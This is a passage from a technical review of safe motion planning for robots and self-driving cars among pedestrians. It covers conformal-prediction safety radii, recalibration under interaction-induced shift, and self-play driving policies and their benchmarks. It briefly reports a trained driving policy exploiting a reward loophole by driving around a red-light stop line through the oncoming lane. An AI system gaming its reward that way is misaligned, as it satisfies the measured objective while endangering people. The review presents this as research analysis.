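If k is greater than N, the radius is infinite. A failure rate of 1% therefore requires at least 99 recordings, and with exactly 99 the safety radius is the largest error among them. A rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 recordings.

The safety radius can be unstable when people choose between distinct actions. Suppose the forecaster always predicts that the pedestrian will wait, and its error is at most 0.3 m for those who wait and exactly 6 m for those who cross. If nine of the 99 pedestrians crossed, the 90th smallest error belongs to someone who waited, so the radius is at most 0.3 m. If ten crossed, it is 6 m. With one more crossing, the car goes from ignoring the possibility of crossing to keeping clear of the whole lane. Both radii follow correctly from the rule, because an allowed failure rate of 10% lets the car ignore almost anything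 that fewer than 10% of people do.

### An average over people and scenes

The guarantee is an average over all the people and scenes that the recordings represent. As Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, points out, it may not hold for every part of that range. Suppose that 5% of the pedestrians at a crossing are children and that every child runs outside the safety radius. The overall failure rate is still only 10% if the radius fails for 5.3% of adults:

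0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.053 = 0.10

The guarantee would then be intact even though the radius protected none of the children.

A designer can calibrate a separate radius for children, but this requires enough recordings of children and a car that recognizes them. De Groot, Sridharan and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Motion Planning and Prediction via Partitioned Scenario Replay*, use a related idea without conformal prediction. They note that people's movements vary with age and surroundings. Their planner groups recorded paths by situation, finds the group that matches the present situation, and avoids a sample of paths from it. Every group must contain enough paths to support the chosen failure rate, so finer groups require more data.

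De Groot and colleagues demonstrated the planner on a mobile robot among real pedestrians, and it needed no initial model of how people walk. The guarantee still holds only on average within each group, and a group defined by position and speed could contain both children and adults.

The 90% is also an average over the sets of recordings the designer might have collected. With 99 errors, about one set in a hundred gives a safety radius that contains fewer than 82% of future pedestrians. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) therefore uses a stricter version, which holds with a chosen confidence for the recordings the designer actually has.

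### Why a reacting person breaks the guarantee

All of this requires the past and future errors to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Prashar explains that this condition is weaker than independence, since exchangeable errors may depend on one another. But it rules out a change in behaviour between the recordings and the next encounter, because the next error would then no longer be equally likely to take each rank.

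The robot can cause this change itself. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car. Recordings of such crossings are not exchangeable with a new encounter in which the car accelerates. When a robot changes people's behaviour by changing its own plan, it causes an interaction-induced distribution shift, which Binny and Dixit call endogenous.

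Calibration is circular here because the safety radius affects the robot's plan, the plan affects what people do, and their behaviour determines the errors from which the designer calculates the radius. Suppose the car recorded its 99 errors while passing the kerb at walking pace. The errors were small, so the car adopts a small radius and starts to pass faster and closer. Pedestrians respond by stepping back, hesitating or hurrying across, and the errors grow. If the designer recalculates the radius from these larger errors, the car becomes more cautious and people change their behaviour again.

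Huang and colleagues criticize two earlier ways of choosing the safety radius. The first calibrates the radius in advance on simulated people with no robot present, so it misses any reaction to the robot. The second adjusts the radius during operation, but its guarantee covers only the average failure rate over a very long time. The robot would need a long warm-up among real people before that guarantee became meaningful. Some models, such as that of Börve and colleagues, make people's decisions depend on the robot's position. These models predict the reaction directly, but the guarantee again depends on the model.

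### Carrying the guarantee from one plan to the next

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues let the plan change only between episodes. Within an episode, the robot repeats the same plan many times, so the errors it records are exchangeable.

1. The robot starts with a safety radius r₀ that is large enough for its first plan, such as 2 m.

2. It carries out the plan n times and records the largest forecast error in each run. From these errors it takes a value q that would be a valid safety radius if the plan stayed the same. The method chooses a slightly larger error than usual to allow for an unrepresentative sample. With 1,000 runs, a failure rate of 10% and 95% confidence, it takes the 939th smallest error, where the ordinary rule would take the 901st.

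3. The planner calculates how far the next change of plan could move the person, and adds this distance to q.

4. The robot makes a new plan with the resulting safety radius, and the next episode begins.

The third step uses two bounds. A number β limits how far the person can move for each unit of change in the robot's controls. A second number, L, limits how much the controls change for each metre of change in the safety radius. Their product κ = βL is therefore the greatest distance the person can move for each metre by which the safety radius changes. The new radius has to satisfy

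r_new ≥ q + κ |r_new − r_old|

The new radius is on both sides because the planner needs it to work out how far the person might move. If κ is less than 1, the smallest radius that satisfies the condition is

r_new = (q + κ r_old) / (1 + κ) if q ≤ r_old

r_new = (q − κ r_old) / (1 − κ) if q > r_old

Suppose the old safety radius is 2 m, the recorded errors support 1 m, and κ is 0.25. The new radius is (1 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.2 m. The car cannot reduce it to 1 m immediately, because the smaller radius changes the car's plan and the person may move up to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 m in response. If the errors still support 1 m after the next episode, the radius falls to 1.04 m.

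Ideally, the safety radius settles at a value that is exactly right for the behaviour it produces. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that such a value exists. They prove that, apart from sampling error, the distance to it shrinks in each episode by a factor of at most

2κ / (1 − κ)

This factor is less than 1 only if κ < 1/3. At κ = 0.25 it is two thirds, so the distance shrinks by at least a third each time. Even then, a sampling error of C in each value of q can leave the safety radius up to C/(1 − 3κ) from where it should settle. At κ = 0.25, errors of 5 cm could leave it 20 cm off.

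The safety guarantee applies to each new plan before the robot carries it out, even if the radius hasn't settled, provided the bounds are correct and the planner can find a plan with the required clearance. But in each episode, there is up to a 5% chance that an unrepresentative sample invalidates the guarantee. Over 20 episodes, the probability that all the guarantees hold could be as low as 36%.

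The robot also needs an initial safety radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest using a worst-case bound, a radius large enough for any plan the robot might follow. In effect, the robot begins with worst-case planning and becomes less cautious as it collects data.

### A pedestrian who edges away

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and pedestrian. Assuming distances are in metres, the pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s and also moves away from the car at 1/(s² + 1) m/s, where s is the distance between them. This reaction adds 0.5 m/s at 1 m and 0.1 m/s at 3 m. By design, the forecaster ignores the reaction and predicts a straight walk. The car must stay at least 0.8 m from the pedestrian throughout a five-second run.

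Each episode had 1,000 runs, with a permitted failure rate of 10%. The safety radius fell from its cautious starting value and settled at about 0.78 m, which also lowered the car's planning cost. At least 90% of the pedestrians stayed within the safety radius of their predicted paths, as the guarantee requires.

The researchers compared this with three methods that don't fully account for the pedestrian's reaction. One recalibrated after every episode but added no margin for the change of plan. Its coverage, the share of pedestrians who stayed within the safety radius, fell to near zero in the early episodes and recovered once the radius had stabilized. The other two calibrated only once and ended with a radius of about 0.54 m, and their coverage also fell to near zero.

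The simulation clearly demonstrates the shift, but it exaggerates how suddenly coverage collapses. The simulated pedestrians differ only through random noise, which moves them about 11 cm in each direction over a whole run. They all respond to the car in almost the same way, so a new plan can push nearly all of them outside the safety radius at once. Real pedestrians vary much more, and some would probably stay inside it.

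Low coverage also doesn't mean that the car hit the pedestrians. The simulated pedestrians move away from the car, so when they leave the predicted path, they are mostly getting out of its way. A real pedestrian might step in front of the car instead, and the same forecast error would then be much more dangerous.

The second test simulated a drone flying among five others. The safety radius fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after one episode and to about 1 m after five, while the drone made faster progress towards its goal. The researchers used κ = 0.6, which is too high for their proof of convergence. The radius still settled, probably because it kept shrinking. Their proof gives a factor of 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75 at κ = 0.6, for an episode in which the radius shrinks.

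This test gives little evidence about safety, because no method had any collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had trained together to avoid collisions, so a change in one drone's plan had little effect on them.

### A pedestrian who either goes or stops

The method depends on a smooth bound on people's reactions. Such a bound suits a pedestrian who edges aside. If the car passes 10 cm closer and the pedestrian moves over another 2 cm, a small κ describes the reaction well.

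The pedestrian at the kerb instead looks at the gap in front of the car and either crosses or waits. Suppose reducing the safety radius by 10 cm makes the car arrive just enough sooner that the pedestrian waits. By the time the car arrives, they are 6 m from where they would have been if they had crossed, so κ has to be at least 60. If a change of 1 cm is enough, κ has to be at least 600. No finite κ covers every case, because an arbitrarily small change in the plan can reverse the decision.

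With κ = 60, the update rule is almost useless. Even if the recorded errors supported a safety radius of 1 m, the rule would only reduce a 6 m radius to 5.92 m. If the errors were larger than the old radius, no new radius could satisfy the condition.

The bound can be far too loose even for smooth reactions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues warn that β grows exponentially with the length of the plan. If the car and pedestrian in their simulation always stay at least 0.8 m apart, the formula gives a β of about 190. This would allow a change of 1 m/s in the car's speed to move the pedestrian by 190 m, but the push can't change the pedestrian's position by more than about 6 m between two runs.

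They suggest estimating the sensitivity from data instead. The designer tries a range of safety radii and measures how much the pedestrian's path changes between them. For a pedestrian who either goes or stops, the estimate keeps rising as the radii get closer together. The comparison also requires the same person, with the same intentions, to respond to two plans. A designer can repeat a simulation with the same random noise, but a real pedestrian at the kerb responds to only one plan.

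The car's plan may not change smoothly either. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show that it does if the planning problem is convex and has a single, well-behaved solution. But a car can often pass in front of a pedestrian or behind them, and a slightly larger safety radius may make it switch.

### When only some people change their minds

The share of pedestrians who cross may change gradually even though each person's decision can change suddenly. People need different gaps before they feel safe to cross, so a slightly slower car may persuade only a few more of them. If a new plan changes the decisions of at most 5% of pedestrians, the failure rate rises by at most 5 percentage points, however far those people move. The designer can therefore keep the failure rate within 10% by calibrating the safety radius for 5%.

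Prashar's planner does something similar with an ambiguity set around the distribution of past errors. The set contains every distribution within a chosen KL divergence of the recorded one, and the safety radius has to contain the next error with the required probability under all of them. With 99 errors and a failure rate of 10%, Prashar's formulas lead to these results:

| KL radius of the ambiguity set | Safety radius |
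|---|---|
| 0 | 90th smallest error |
| 0.02 | 95th smallest error |
| 0.14 | Largest error |
| 0.15 or more | Infinite |

This covers a pedestrian who changes from waiting to crossing, if enough people in the data crossed. But any finite safety radius it produces equals one of the recorded errors. Like the set of Börve and colleagues, this one leaves out anything missing from the data, so it cannot protect against reactions that cause errors larger than those recorded. Adding a distance, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do, can protect against errors that are only slightly larger.

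*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a set that allows for both small changes in every error and arbitrary changes in a small share of them. If every error could grow by 20 cm and 5% of people could do anything, the designer would take roughly the 95th smallest of 99 errors and add 20 cm.

Rahaman and colleagues apply this to changes in outside conditions. Their planner observes a factor such as traffic density and calibrates using synthetic data that a generative model produces for that density. The set allows for differences between the synthetic data and reality. They tested the method only on simulated agents. The method could help when a street becomes crowded, but traffic density alone does not determine how a pedestrian responds to a particular plan.

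To choose the size of the set, the designer needs to know how much the robot will change people's behaviour. Prashar estimates this with a formula. The planner waits until another vehicle falls outside its predicted region, then enlarges the past errors according to the distance d between the two vehicles:

new error = old error / (1 − γ exp(−d² / 2h²))

Here γ sets the strength of the interaction and h sets how far it extends. With γ = 0.5, the errors double when the vehicles are almost touching and hardly change when they are far apart. The planner estimates the KL divergence between the distributions of the enlarged and original errors, and uses it as the radius of the ambiguity set.

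Prashar describes the formula as heuristic. It depends only on distance, so it predicts the same change in behaviour whether the robot brakes or accelerates, although a pedestrian at the kerb might respond to these in opposite ways. The planner also enlarges the region only after a forecast has failed, which may be too late for someone who has just stepped into the road.

Prashar tested the planner in a traffic simulator in which the other vehicles followed a policy learned from recordings of human driving. The simulation varied their speeds by up to 20% to create less familiar behaviour. Prashar reports that the planner was safer and less cautious. However, no people took part, and the simulated drivers' reactions may differ from those of people facing a robot.

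### Recalibrating until behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit measure the shift by letting it happen. Their robot starts without a safety radius and records how the other agents behave. It calculates a radius from the errors, plans with it, records the new behaviour and repeats the process. To prevent large swings, it combines the old radius with the newly measured one:

r_new = (1 − γ) r_old + γ r_measured

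In this formula, γ sets the weight of the new measurement and was 0.8 or 0.9 in the main tests. The robot stops recalibrating when the safety radius hardly changes between rounds.

The process converges if the product of two sensitivities is less than 1: how much people's behaviour changes when the safety radius changes, and how much the safety radius changes when behaviour does. Binny and Dixit measure the change in behaviour with the Wasserstein distance between distributions. This suits a mixed group of pedestrians, because a small change in the share who cross produces only a small distance.

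They argue that, under mild assumptions, the second sensitivity is at most 1. But in the earlier example, one more pedestrian in 99 increased the safety radius from 0.3 m to 6 m. Moving 1% of pedestrians by 6 m shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of only 0.06 m, so the radius changes by almost a hundred times as much. Convergence is therefore most doubtful when the share of people who cross is close to the permitted failure rate.

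Binny and Dixit tested the method in simulations with two and three agents that plan around one another. The designer allowed the forecast to miss an agent's true position 15% of the time with two agents and 10% with three. Each cell gives the result for two agents first, then for three. A run succeeds if the robot reaches its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Method | Missed forecasts | Collisions | Successful runs |
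|---|---|---|---|
| No safety radius | – | 43% / 35.17% | 57% / 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.30% / 40.40% | 0% / 2.33% | 90.5% / 88.5% |
| Recalibrated each round | 12.35% / 11.03% | 0.5% / 1% | 96.5% / 87.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 4.10% / 7.10% | 1.5% / 0% | 97% / 97% |

Calibrating the safety radius only once failed in opposite ways. With two agents, the radius was much larger than necessary, and the robot sometimes deadlocked with the other agent. With three agents, the radius was too small, and the forecasts missed four times as often as the designer permitted. A designer therefore can't correct for the person's reaction just by adding a fixed margin to the first radius, because the radius may need to be smaller.

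Recalibration brought the rate of missed forecasts much closer to the limit, and retraining the forecaster in each round gave the most consistent results. The evidence on collisions is weaker because a 1.5% collision rate in the two-agent test is only three of 200 runs, so the differences among the calibrated methods could be chance. With three agents, recalibration without retraining still slightly exceeded the 10% limit. The safety radius appeared to settle after four rounds but started changing again in later rounds.

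No people took part in these tests, which matters especially for the first round. The robot starts with no safety radius, and the guarantee applies only once behaviour has settled. In the two-agent simulation, 43% of runs with no safety radius ended in a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' method is better suited to real people in this respect, because it starts with a large safety radius and has a guarantee for every episode.

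### Simulating the response to each plan

Huang and colleagues avoid collecting these reactions from real people by simulating them while the robot plans. In each planning cycle, the robot:

- predicts where everyone will go and makes an initial plan without a safety radius
- simulates the people around it many times, on the assumption that it will carry out this plan
- compares the simulated paths with its forecasts and calculates a safety radius for each future moment
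- plans again with these radii, and repeats the simulation and calibration until the plan settles or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The robot then carries out the first few steps of the final plan and starts again. The planner penalizes large differences between successive plans, which helps them converge but does not guarantee that they will.

This method addresses the circularity more directly than the others because its calibration data come from people's simulated responses to the plan the robot is considering. It can also handle a pedestrian who either goes or stops, if the simulator includes that choice. The method doesn't require a bound on how strongly people react, and the first plan, which has no safety radius, needs to be run only in simulation.

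The guarantee is weaker in one respect than that of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, because it covers each future moment separately. The risk over a whole plan can therefore be several times higher than the risk at any one moment, as it could for Fisac and colleagues' drone. Many of the errors the robot uses also come from overlapping parts of the same simulated episodes. These errors tend to be alike, so they may contain less information than the same number of independent errors.

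More importantly, the guarantee requires real people to behave like the simulated ones. Huang and colleagues simulate people with ORCA, in which each person heads for a goal and chooses a velocity that avoids collisions with everyone nearby. They point out that robots trained with ORCA crowds have worked in the real world without further tuning. This is some evidence that the simulator is useful, but it doesn't establish that prediction errors in simulation are exchangeable with those for real people. Huang and colleagues ran their own experiments in simulated crowds, where they found a good balance between efficiency, consideration for people and accurate estimates of uncertainty.

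ORCA also makes the simulated people cooperative. If the robot evaluates a plan that cuts across someone's path, the simulated person moves aside, and the robot calibrates its safety radius on that response. The robot may then rely on people to make room, like Sadigh and colleagues' planner, which merges because it predicts that the other driver will brake. A pedestrian looking at their phone might keep walking, and the safety radius would not allow for this unless the simulator included people who fail to notice the robot.

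## Training against a population of simulated road users

Huang and colleagues' robot simulates people's responses while it plans. A designer can also run the simulation in advance, by training a neural network to drive among simulated road users who differ in their aims and in how careful they are. The trained network, called a policy, maps the car's observations directly to an action. It doesn't compute a worst case while driving, because it learned during training to handle road users who behave badly.

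How well this works depends on the mix of partners. Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, maximizes the average reward over all simulated encounters. If 10% of the simulated pedestrians at the kerb step out without warning, the policy learns to keep its speed, as the expected-cost planner does. It learns to slow down only if the designer raises that share above 20%, where slowing down earns the higher average reward. The share of badly behaved partners therefore determines how cautious the policy is, as the radius does for an ambiguity set, and the designer has to choose it too.

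Researchers disagree about whether the partners also have to resemble people. Some argue that enough variety makes human data unnecessary. Others argue that a policy that has never learned from human driving will not fit in with human drivers.

### GIGAFLOW and its simulated drivers

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator that Apple used to train a driving policy entirely through self-play, without human data. Each simulated world has up to 150 road users, compared with two cars in FormulaZero's self-play, and the same network controls all of them. GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors. In under ten days, the network collects 1.6 billion km of experience, or about 9,500 years of driving.

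The road users behave differently because each has its own reward:

R = R_goal + R_collision + R_off-road + R_comfort + R_lane + R_velocity + R_reverse + R_stop-line + R_timestep

The simulator draws random weights for these terms at the start of each episode. A driver with a low weight on collisions takes more risks, one with a low weight on stop lines runs red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling but not those of anyone else. Because its inputs don't show in advance whether an approaching car is careful, it has to learn to drive safely around both careful and careless drivers.

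Cusumano-Towner and colleagues want a defensive driver that does not need others to cooperate, so they also add errors to the simulated drivers' behavior. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. The researchers leave these drivers' experience out of the training data so that the network learns to deal with the errors without learning to make them.

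The simulated pedestrians are less varied than the drivers. GIGAFLOW represents a pedestrian as a very small road user that follows the same steering equations as a car, so pedestrians cannot step sideways or turn on the spot. Like a prototype library, the population leaves out any behaviour that its road users cannot produce.

### What the benchmark scores measure

The GIGAFLOW policy was trained without human driving data. Without further training, it beat the best earlier planners on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax driving benchmarks. On nuPlan it scored 93.8 out of 100. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judge that it could have avoided only five of those collisions.

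In both nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. The researchers nevertheless describe these tests as driving among human road users. The cars' starting positions come from recordings of real traffic, as do their paths in Waymax. Pedestrians in nuPlan walk along their recorded paths whatever the car being tested does.

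A planner can also score high on nuPlan with little skill in dealing with other road users. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 92.13 for a rule-based planner that follows its lane, compares 15 possible manoeuvres and checks them for collisions. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reached 93.1 with about a thousandth of GIGAFLOW's data and without self-play. A high nuPlan score is therefore weak evidence that GIGAFLOW's varied partners made its policy more robust.

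In a separate simulation, the policy drove an average of 3 million km between incidents. Every other road user was a copy of the policy, with its reward weights set to put safety first. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for drivers in the United States, but human drivers never have such uniform, safety-first traffic.

The CARLA results are more relevant to the pedestrian at the kerb. The policy committed few infractions, but 20% of them involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react when the car tried to avoid them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the benchmark and argue that only a policy tailored to such scenarios could prevent the collisions. But a real pedestrian looking at their phone may also step out and fail to react. The worst-case planner slows to 22 km/h before the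 pedestrian moves, while a policy trained for average performance slows down only if such pedestrians were common enough in training.

### Conventions that people do not share

When two cars meet on a narrow road, both can keep left or both can keep right. Either convention works as long as both drivers follow it. Self-play rewards a policy for coordinating with copies of itself, so the policy may settle on the convention that people don't use.

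In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that agents trained through self-play did well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. They tested the agents in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare meals together. Agents trained alongside a model of human play were better partners for people.

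Distelzweig and colleagues found a similar pattern in driving. They trained policies through self-play for 100 billion steps and tested them at intervals during training. A policy caused almost no collisions when driving with copies of itself. It caused at least ten times as many among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and that rate did not fall steadily with more training. The collision rate was highest among cars that replayed recorded human driving.

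Every driver in training had the same reward, so these policies were exposed to little variety. Distelzweig and colleagues credit GIGAFLOW's random rewards with narrowing the gap, although they did not test the GIGAFLOW policy. Their results are good evidence that a policy needs varied partners, but do not establish whether those partners have to be human.

They also propose a less demanding remedy. A rule-based planner drives the car until all its options fail, and then the learned policy suggests several actions. The planner checks each one by simulating the next second, assuming that other road users keep their current velocity. This combination outscored the policy alone in nearly every test, but it requires safety calculations on the road, which a well-trained policy was supposed to make unnecessary.

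### A policy for the streets of Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed GIGAFLOW's approach, aiming to eventually drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two policies on a detailed map of the city, with random reward weights for each driver. Each network had about a tenth as many parameters as GIGAFLOW's. The policies were trained on 57 and 630 simulated years of experience, far less than GIGAFLOW's.

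On three CARLA tests, the two policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for GIGAFLOW. Collisions explain little of this gap. The policy with fewer collisions hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did, but it often broke traffic rules.

Some of these violations came from loopholes in the reward. Training penalized a car for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues found this in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed. In most of the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but their own simulator does not.

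The policy also disregarded stop signs, partly by design. The map did not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, so the researchers set no penalty for crossing either. In 62% of the 117 violations they reviewed, the car had nobody to give way to. In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The clearest sign of an unfamiliar convention came from 63 test scenes in which one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one scene. The cars had learned to take turns but not who has priority. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first, so a car following this convention could pull out from the side road in front of them.

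The policy's behaviour at pedestrian crossings was no more reliable. It stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it drove in front of them in 15% of scenes, stopped in 14% and passed behind them in 71%. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, but it is safe only if the pedestrian keeps walking. Someone who turned back would walk into the car's path. In training, no pedestrian turned back, because they all followed paths computed in advance.

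### How a car learns to depend on others

Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. In some failures, the policy's car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. In others, it pulled out to overtake while a CARLA car was coming the other way. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved, because the CARLA car had no rule for making room and the policy did nothing to end the standoff.

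The researchers don't explain how this dependence develops, but self-play gives it an obvious cause. Suppose that merging into a small gap saves time worth 0.05, a collision costs 1, and the driver behind brakes with probability p. Merging has an average benefit of

0.05 − (1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 0.95. Early in training, the other drivers are clumsy and merging doesn't pay. But the same network also controls the driver behind, who loses reward in a collision and therefore learns to brake. Once p reaches 0.99, merging has an average benefit of 0.04, so the policy does it more often. This gives the network more practice at braking for merging cars, which makes merging safer still. If the trained policy then meets people who brake only 90% of the time, merging has an average cost of 0.05.

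Sadigh and colleagues' planner also relies on other drivers to brake, but a designer can inspect the model it uses to predict their responses. A self-play policy contains no separate model of the other driver, so its reliance on others braking may become visible only when someone tests it with different partners.

GIGAFLOW's blind drivers should weaken this effect. If 5% of drivers never saw the merging car, p could not exceed 0.95 and merging would no longer be worthwhile in this example. In GIGAFLOW, though, at most 5% of drivers are affected, and only some of the time. A merge that saves more time than the one in this example would still be worthwhile on average.

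Training with careless partners does not automatically produce a careful policy either. The training in Tartu included drivers with almost no aversion to collisions. About 19% of random pairs would include a driver whose collision weight was below 0.1, but these pairs accounted for 49% of collisions. The other driver's collision weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that one driver can do only so much to avoid a crash. That is probably right for some of these collisions, and it limits how much robustness a policy can gain from training with bad drivers.

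### Adding 30 minutes of human driving

Human-regularized self-play keeps the simulated partners but penalizes the policy for departing too far from human behaviour. Cornelisse and Vinitsky introduced it for driving in 2024, in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. The method improved coordination with recorded traffic, but their simulator was so slow that five days of training produced only 140 million steps in 200 traffic scenes.

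With a much faster simulator, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one graphics processor. They first train a network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. This network, the anchor, then stays fixed while a second network learns through self-play. The second network minimizes

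L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ E[ D_KL( τ(· | o) ‖ π_θ(· | o) ) ]

Here o is what the car observes, τ gives the anchor's probability for each action, and π_θ gives the policy's. L_PPO is the usual loss of proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward is +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. D_KL is the same Kullback-Leibler divergence that Börve and colleagues use for their ambiguity sets, and λ, set to 0.075, is its weight. The average E is over the situations the policy gets into, including many that are missing from the human recordings.

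Suppose the anchor gives way at a junction with probability 0.9. The divergence is zero if the policy does the same, 0.37 if it gives way half the time and 3.8 if it gives way only 1% of the time. The penalty is therefore small when the policy departs somewhat from human habits, but large when it abandons a choice that people usually make. Some departure is useful because the anchor drives poorly. By itself, it completed only 37% of the test scenes without colliding or leaving the road, while the policy trained with it completed 97%.

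The main test uses 10,000 recorded traffic scenes not used in training. The policy controls one car, and all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The table compares policies trained with and without human driving, along with SMART, an imitation-learning model trained on 52 days of recordings.

| Measure | Definition | Self-play only | Self-play plus 30 minutes | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
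| Score | Share of runs that reach the destination without a collision or leaving the road | 0.967 | 0.968 | 0.654 |
| Collision rate | Share of runs with any collision | 2.7% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| At-fault collision rate | Share of runs in which the car hits a vehicle that is in front of it and that it is moving towards | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Off-road rate | Share of runs in which the car crosses the edge of the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
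| Route progress | How much of the recorded route the car completes | 100% | 99.8% | 88.5% |
| Realism | How closely speeds, distances to others and positions on the road match the recordings, from 0 to 1 | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

Anchoring the car's behavior to thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. But the car also left the road more than twice as often, so the share of successful runs hardly changed. The driving did become more human and less rushed. The average time to get through a scene rose from 3.8 to 6.4 seconds, and the car's average distance ahead of or behind the recorded car along the route fell from 13.3 m to 5.6 m.

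The remaining collisions were also less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues measure severity by the change in the car's velocity at impact:

Δv = m_other / (m_car + m_other) × 1.1 × closing speed

This change exceeded 15 mph in 23.3% of at-fault collisions without human driving and in 2.0% with it. It is a good measure of the risk to people inside the car, but not of the risk to pedestrians. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the car's velocity changes by only 0.5 m/s (about 1.2 mph), while the pedestrian's changes by more than 10 m/s.

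The method also takes more from human traffic than 30 minutes of driving. Both self-play policies trained in up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which supplied the roads, starting positions and destinations. At nine seconds each, these scenes cover 125 hours. A policy trained with the same 30 minutes of human driving but only ten scenes caused collisions in about 14% of test runs. This supports the view that a policy needs varied experience, even though the anchor improves it further.

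*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses much more human data. It uses a large reference model, trained on recorded traffic, to reward the policy during self-play for behaving as a person might. Chang and colleagues report that the resulting policies are competitive with the best imitation learning while keeping self-play's ability to scale. Cornelisse and colleagues object that pedestrians and cyclists in that training also followed recorded human paths, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reference model. In their own self-play, the policy controls every road user.

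### Recorded people cannot react

The results against human recordings are limited as evidence about people because a recorded person can't respond to the car. If the pedestrian at the kerb crossed because the original car slowed down, the recorded pedestrian will still walk into the path of a test car that keeps its speed. The test then counts a collision that a live pedestrian might have avoided by waiting. If the original pedestrian waited because the car kept its speed, the recorded one will also wait for a test car that slows down, although a live pedestrian might step out. A replay can therefore make a policy look either more dangerous or safer than it is.

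Replays also favour cars that drive like the original one. The recorded traffic leaves room for the original car, so a test car that follows the same path at the same times will rarely hit anything. The anchor brings the policy closer to that path, which could reduce collisions even if the policy is no better at dealing with people.

Some of Cornelisse and colleagues' results point in this direction. They repeated the test on 200 scenes with many interactions, once with recorded traffic and once with IDM cars, which can at least brake for the car ahead. The table gives the at-fault collision rates for policies trained on 50,000 scenes.

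| Human driving used in training | Recorded traffic | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Anchoring to thirty minutes of human driving reduced at-fault collisions by 2.3 percentage points in recorded traffic, but by only 1.0 point in traffic that could react. With three hours of human driving, the reductions were 2.1 and 0.2 points. The reported errors are 0.3 to 0.5 points, which is probably too small because each scene was run ten times. The anchor still seems to help, but testing in recorded traffic may exaggerate how much. SMART's at-fault rate was 2.7% in the recorded version of these scenes, so the clear advantage over imitation learning on this measure also disappeared.

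Another experiment shows more directly that a policy can do very well on the replay test without any experience of how others respond. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies only against recorded traffic, which did not react to them. In recorded traffic, these policies had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3%, lower than any of the self-play policies. When they drove among copies of themselves, the rate rose to 0.8–1.2%.

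The case for training without human data has the same gap. GIGAFLOW's test traffic was rule-based cars and pedestrians that could not react to the policy as people would. On this evidence, training with varied partners clearly makes a policy more robust, and some human driving data probably helps it follow human conventions. It is unknown how much either would reduce collisions with real people.

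Cusumano-Towner, Distelzweig, Cornelisse, Sisask and their colleagues all tested their driving policies in simulation, and none reports a trial with live participants or on a public road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say researchers must transfer such policies to real vehicles before making claims about how well they work there. Sisask and colleagues intend to drive in Tartu but consider their policies' collision and off-road rates too high for real traffic.

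## What caution costs, and whether people exploit it

Too much caution makes a racing car lose to its rival, but around people it makes a car get in their way and may teach them that they can always go first. Some planners severely restrict the car's movement for safety. Under the worst-case bound, a car could not pass a child at the kerb at any speed, and with Börve and colleagues' robust MPC, the automated car crossed first in fewer than 2% of simulated runs.

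### Why a cautious robot freezes

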